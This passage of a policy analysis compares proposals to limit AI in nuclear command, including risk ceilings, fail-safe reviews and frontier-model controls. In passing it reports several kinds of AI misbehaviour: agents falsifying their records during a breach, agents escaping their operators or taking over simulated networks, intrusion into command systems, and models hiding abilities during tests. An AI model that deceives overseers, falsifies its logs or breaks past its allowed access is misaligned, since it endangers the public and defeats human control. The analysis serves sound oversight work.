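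A strict ban would also rule out software that might prevent a war. CNAS (2024), an American defence policy think tank, argues that well-designed AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and helping a country's forces survive a first strike. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that better warning could prevent close calls, but doubts systems trained without real data on nuclear war. It is therefore plausible but unproven that AI would improve early warning, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

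A norm could reduce this drawback by permitting the uses that participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop considered low-risk. One example is predicting when a missile part will wear out, which is low-risk because a technician can inspect the part before replacing it.

But if the norm also excludes AI software that defends networks, it could increase the risk from intruders that it is supposed to reduce. In the starting example, the norm leaves 80% of the risk from bypass routes. If that risk grew by a quarter because defenders lacked AI, it would return to its original level (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), eliminating the norm's benefit against intruders.

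### A framework for the five recognised nuclear powers

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) is one of the more detailed proposals for a broad norm. It would allow AI as decision support but require people to keep control over starting and carrying out every nuclear decision, including assessing the AI's output. The institute wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, after three years of unofficial talks among experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States.

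Several of its measures apply to the equipment. An air gap (no network connection) would separate launch command from early warning and decision support. A government that used probabilistic AI to detect threats would need to compare its results with another source. Researchers would also study fail-safes such as redundant algorithms that do the same task but learn from different datasets, which makes them less likely to make the same mistake.

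The five governments would promise not to use AI to tamper with each other's nuclear command, poison its data or attack its crisis communications. They would also avoid systems that could start a pre-emptive strike based on a prediction. Each would regularly audit the AI in its own nuclear command. A joint declaration by their leaders would cover decision support and communications as well as the launch decision, and the UN Security Council could endorse it.

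In the formula, the framework mainly raises *e*, because it covers the supporting systems that the Biden–Xi statement leaves out. The air gap and the second source of warning also make a corrupted AI less dangerous, which raises *d*. The promise not to attack nuclear command would lower *b*, but only for attacks by the five states that made it. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would be outside the framework at first, but the institute hopes to include them later.

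The promise would not bind an AI that nobody controls, and the ban on harmful AI refers to "intent to cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access". A company whose agents broke into a nuclear network while looking for something else would have had no such intent. The institute does acknowledge that nobody knows whether future algorithms "would even allow effective human control".

The main objection is that the governments may never agree and that, if they did, outsiders could not tell whether they were complying. The institute itself lists ten obstacles, including secrecy, distrust and the possibility that a state would deny the risks to reassure its public while investing heavily in the technology. It still thought the declaration should be achievable, because all five had made similar statements separately or in small groups. But none of the five later voted for resolution 80/23, which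 made a similar demand.

The institute concedes that algorithms are harder to verify than missiles because they can't be seen, so it would promote explainability first and leave transparency for the distant future. National auditors could check the air gap and the second source of warning directly, but foreign inspectors could do so only if the government let them into the building.

### AI attacks on nuclear command

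Two members of an unofficial US–China dialogue have proposed rules for attacks that nobody ordered. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai set out their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), published shortly before the September summit between Trump and Xi. Both worry that one country's AI system might interfere with the other's nuclear command, leaving the targeted country's leaders minutes to decide whether the rival government was responsible.

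According to The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. This is narrower than a ban because an officer could still order such an attack and let an AI carry it out. Once inside the network, the AI might go further than the officer intended, and the country under attack could not know what the officer had ordered.

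Jiang would ban AI from making decisions about nuclear use on its own and from attacking nuclear command autonomously. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Finally, he proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

The limits on attacks would reduce *b*. Most exclusion norms cover only what a state installs in its own nuclear command, while these limits would cover what its AI does to a rival's. A military that needed human approval for each such attack would probably keep its agents away from nuclear networks by default, which would also leave fewer agents able to cause an accident. But the rule would not restrain an agent that had already escaped its operators, and it does not address forged evidence or persuasion.

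Compliance would be difficult to check because the evidence would be on the attacker's computers. The victim might be able to show that there was an intrusion, and perhaps trace it to a country, but could not see whether a person had approved it. A government could therefore blame a malfunction for an attack it had ordered, and might not be believed if its AI really had malfunctioned. Records might also be unreliable, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs during the Hugging Face breach. Governments could agree to keep tamper-resistant logs of who authorised each operation and to show the relevant part after an incident, but this would reveal some of their methods.

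A hotline might help, but Chinese officials may not answer it in a crisis. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that they refused American calls on an existing military line during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She writes that Chinese officials avoid communicating until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 may have the same problem, and an automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over long before Chinese leaders settle on a response.

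The shared definition would raise *e* by making it harder to describe rubber-stamp approval as human control. Some of the groundwork exists. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams in the dialogue decided to build parallel glossaries so that each side could understand what the other meant. The two glossaries show where meanings differ, but a shared definition would require at least one government to give up a reading that suits it.

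Even an agreed definition would probably rely on governments to assess themselves. For autonomous weapons, Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* says that compliance with the existing rules already depends mainly on each state's own legal reviews, with little outside oversight. Nuclear command is even more secret. A definition would be easier to test if it set practical conditions, such as a minimum time for an officer to examine the original sensor data and a record of how often officers reject the software's assessment. A government could then at least check in its own exercises whether it met them.

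Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared. China's call later that month for AI to remain under human control is compatible with the proposals but sets no such rule.

### A ceiling on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan would judge a nuclear command system by how likely it is to cause a disaster, whatever technology it contains. They suggest governments first agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, then turn this into a measurable limit, such as an annual chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000.

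Their model is nuclear power regulation. American regulators once relied mainly on prescribing safety features, such as backup cooling, without asking how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 regulators put more work into the method. By 1986 they had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. This approach lets engineers choose the design as long as they can show that it is safe enough.

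The calculation uses an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what might happen next. The following numbers are invented, but the steps are based on an example that Saltini and Pan describe:

1. An AI in the warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, on average once in ten years.
2. Backup systems fail to correct the report in 1 of 100 such cases.
3. Officers who check the original data fail to notice the mistake in 1 of 100 of the cases that remain.
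4. The leader receives a recommendation to strike and follows it in 1 of 100 of the cases that get this far.

The annual chance of an accidental launch from this fault is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000,000. That equals the limit for all causes combined, so the government would have to eliminate every other cause or improve the safeguards. If the officers trusted the AI so much that they missed half of its mistakes, the chance would rise to 1 in 200,000, or 50 times the limit, even though a human would still be in the loop.

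A ceiling has some advantages over an exclusion norm. It would apply to a simple dead hand as well as to a neural network, and it would permit any software that made an accident less likely. The idea also has precedents in the American nuclear weapons programme. In 1957 Sandia, a weapons laboratory, produced a report on acceptable probabilities of a premature explosion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* explains that the United States still uses risk assessment to certify that its nuclear weapon systems meet a set of criteria, some of them quantitative.

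But the chance that a weapon explodes in a fire is easier to estimate than the chance that a leader believes a false alarm. Hellman, a cryptographer who has studied nuclear risk for decades, notes that crises vary continuously in severity and that many human factors affect them. He still thinks estimates can be useful if they are right to within a factor of ten or a hundred. A 1% annual chance that deterrence fails would give a child born today worse than even odds of avoiding nuclear war over a lifetime, while a chance of 1 in 100,000,000 would be acceptable. An estimate that crude could show that the risk was intolerable, but not that a government had kept it below a limit of 1 in 10,000,000.

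The historical record is also too short to confirm that the risk is below the proposed ceiling. Rowan notes that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and that no country has launched one accidentally, without authority or through miscalculation. But even if the annual chance of such a launch were 3.7%, about 370,000 times the ceiling, there would be a 5% chance of going 80 years without one.

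This is the main objection to the ceiling, and secrecy strengthens it. Hayes found that data on how well American nuclear command performs in tests remain classified, and that the published framework yields no overall probability that the system would carry out a valid order. To prove compliance, a government would have to show rivals its event trees, which would in effect list ways to make its command system fail. It could more safely share only its method for others to criticise, but they would have to take the numbers on trust.

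The ceiling also works better for error than for misalignment. An event tree can account for linked failures if analysts know how they are linked, but engineers have no record from which to estimate how often a misaligned AI would defeat several safeguards at once. The ceiling would therefore raise *e* mostly by leading governments to remove risky systems, and it would reduce *b* only if analysts included intrusion among the initial faults and guessed its frequency. It would not affect risks outside nuclear command.

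Saltini and Pan acknowledge that probabilistic methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, so they would also keep layers of independent safeguards. They add that countries might find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or too high even at its lowest achievable level. They think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are not enough. It would also give a government a reason to reject a system its engineers could not analyse.

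### Fail-safe reviews

A government can look for weaknesses in its own nuclear command without waiting for its rivals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes fail-safe reviews as periodic, comprehensive examinations of a state's nuclear weapon systems, intended to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. They cover safeguards such as coded locks on the weapons, switches that prevent detonation, and the rule that nobody can launch a weapon alone.

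In 2022 Congress ordered an independent review of the American systems, and the reviewers reported in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has since promoted reviews in other countries through workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. India and Pakistan have joined none of the main declarations on human control, so reviews might reach countries that the exclusion norm has not. In 2026 the organisation called for new reviews that would examine the effects of AI.

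Reviewers with the right clearances could examine the code, suppliers and network connections that foreign inspectors cannot see. They could hire specialists to attack a copy of the warning system with current AI models and then fix the weaknesses. This would reduce *b*, including the part that depends on ordinary software. They could also trace the sources of an intelligence briefing to find out whether a chatbot had written part of it, which would help a government apply its own norm and so raise *e*.

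These benefits last only as long as the review stays up to date. The AI models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks in 2026 did not exist when the American review finished, and contractors have continued to modernise the command system. A review can also do little about a convincing forgery that reaches the president through the news, beyond recommending better ways to check it. It also does not stop an AI from taking power without involving nuclear weapons.

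The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, which works with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it an advantage that strengthening national safeguards requires no "negotiation, treaty, or verification". This is also the main weakness, because a government could appoint loyal reviewers, ignore their findings and announce that its weapons were safe, and other countries would have little basis for disagreeing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative advised that the American review be independent and include significant input from scientists, companies and government experts. Congress received a briefing on the results, but a legislature controlled by a ruling party would provide a much weaker check.

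In February 2026, 75 senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. The group also wanted the five recognised nuclear powers to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures around the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments could make their reviews of these safeguards more credible by publishing the questions, the reviewers' qualifications and how many recommendations they had carried out, without revealing any weakness.

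### Controls on frontier models

The proposals so far all concern nuclear command or attacks on it, so they would not remove most of the other 85% of the risk in the starting example. Controls on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, could reduce that part too. Governments might require companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before using it, keep it in a secure environment, monitor its agents and be able to shut them down. They might also slow the development of more capable models until these measures were ready.

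These controls act on every route at once. If they lowered the whole risk by 10%, that would be more than twice the reduction from the norm in the starting example. Adding the norm would leave about 86% of the original risk (0.9 × 0.955). The two complement each other, and the norm would still provide some protection if a dangerous model got past the controls.

Support for the idea has grown in both countries. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to discuss the pace of AI development, define urgent safety concerns and share research. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi as calling for measures to "forestall loss of control", including technological monitoring and emergency response systems. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human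 extinction from AI, compiled this collection of Chinese statements to show that China is willing to cooperate. The statements are weaker evidence that China would accept a particular limit.

The head of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. According to the South China Morning Post, he suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds instead, with scientists defining the thresholds, and wanted the United States and China to discuss it. One such threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without help. A developer whose model came close to it would have to pause until it showed that it could contain the model.

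The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, already leads parts of the government's safety testing of frontier models, focusing on nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. To reduce *b*, such tests would have to measure whether a model can penetrate command networks or deceive the people who use them, as well as what it knows about weapons.

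Controls on frontier models would miss simple automation and older software, either of which could cause a nuclear accident. They might also miss secret military models, unless governments applied the rules to themselves. People could still give too much authority to a model that had passed every test, so the controls would not replace a limit on delegation.

The greatest obstacle is that the United States and China both expect large military and economic gains from the technology the limits would restrict. The Straits Times reports that Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and that Beijing regards many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. War on the Rocks adds that cheating is hard to detect because AI has many civilian and military uses, and that great powers are reluctant to accept any constraint because AI's future military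 value is uncertain.

Inspectors checking AI development would have somewhat more to look for than those checking a nuclear command bunker. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so satellites can find the biggest data centres and governments can track some of the chips. But inspectors can't tell from a building's power consumption whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers. They would need access to records of the computing work, and perhaps to the model itself, to know whether a developer had crossed a threshold. A capable model might also hide an ability during a test, so even a successful inspection regime would have to include monitoring how models behaved after release, when some of their agents might already have access to other people's networks.
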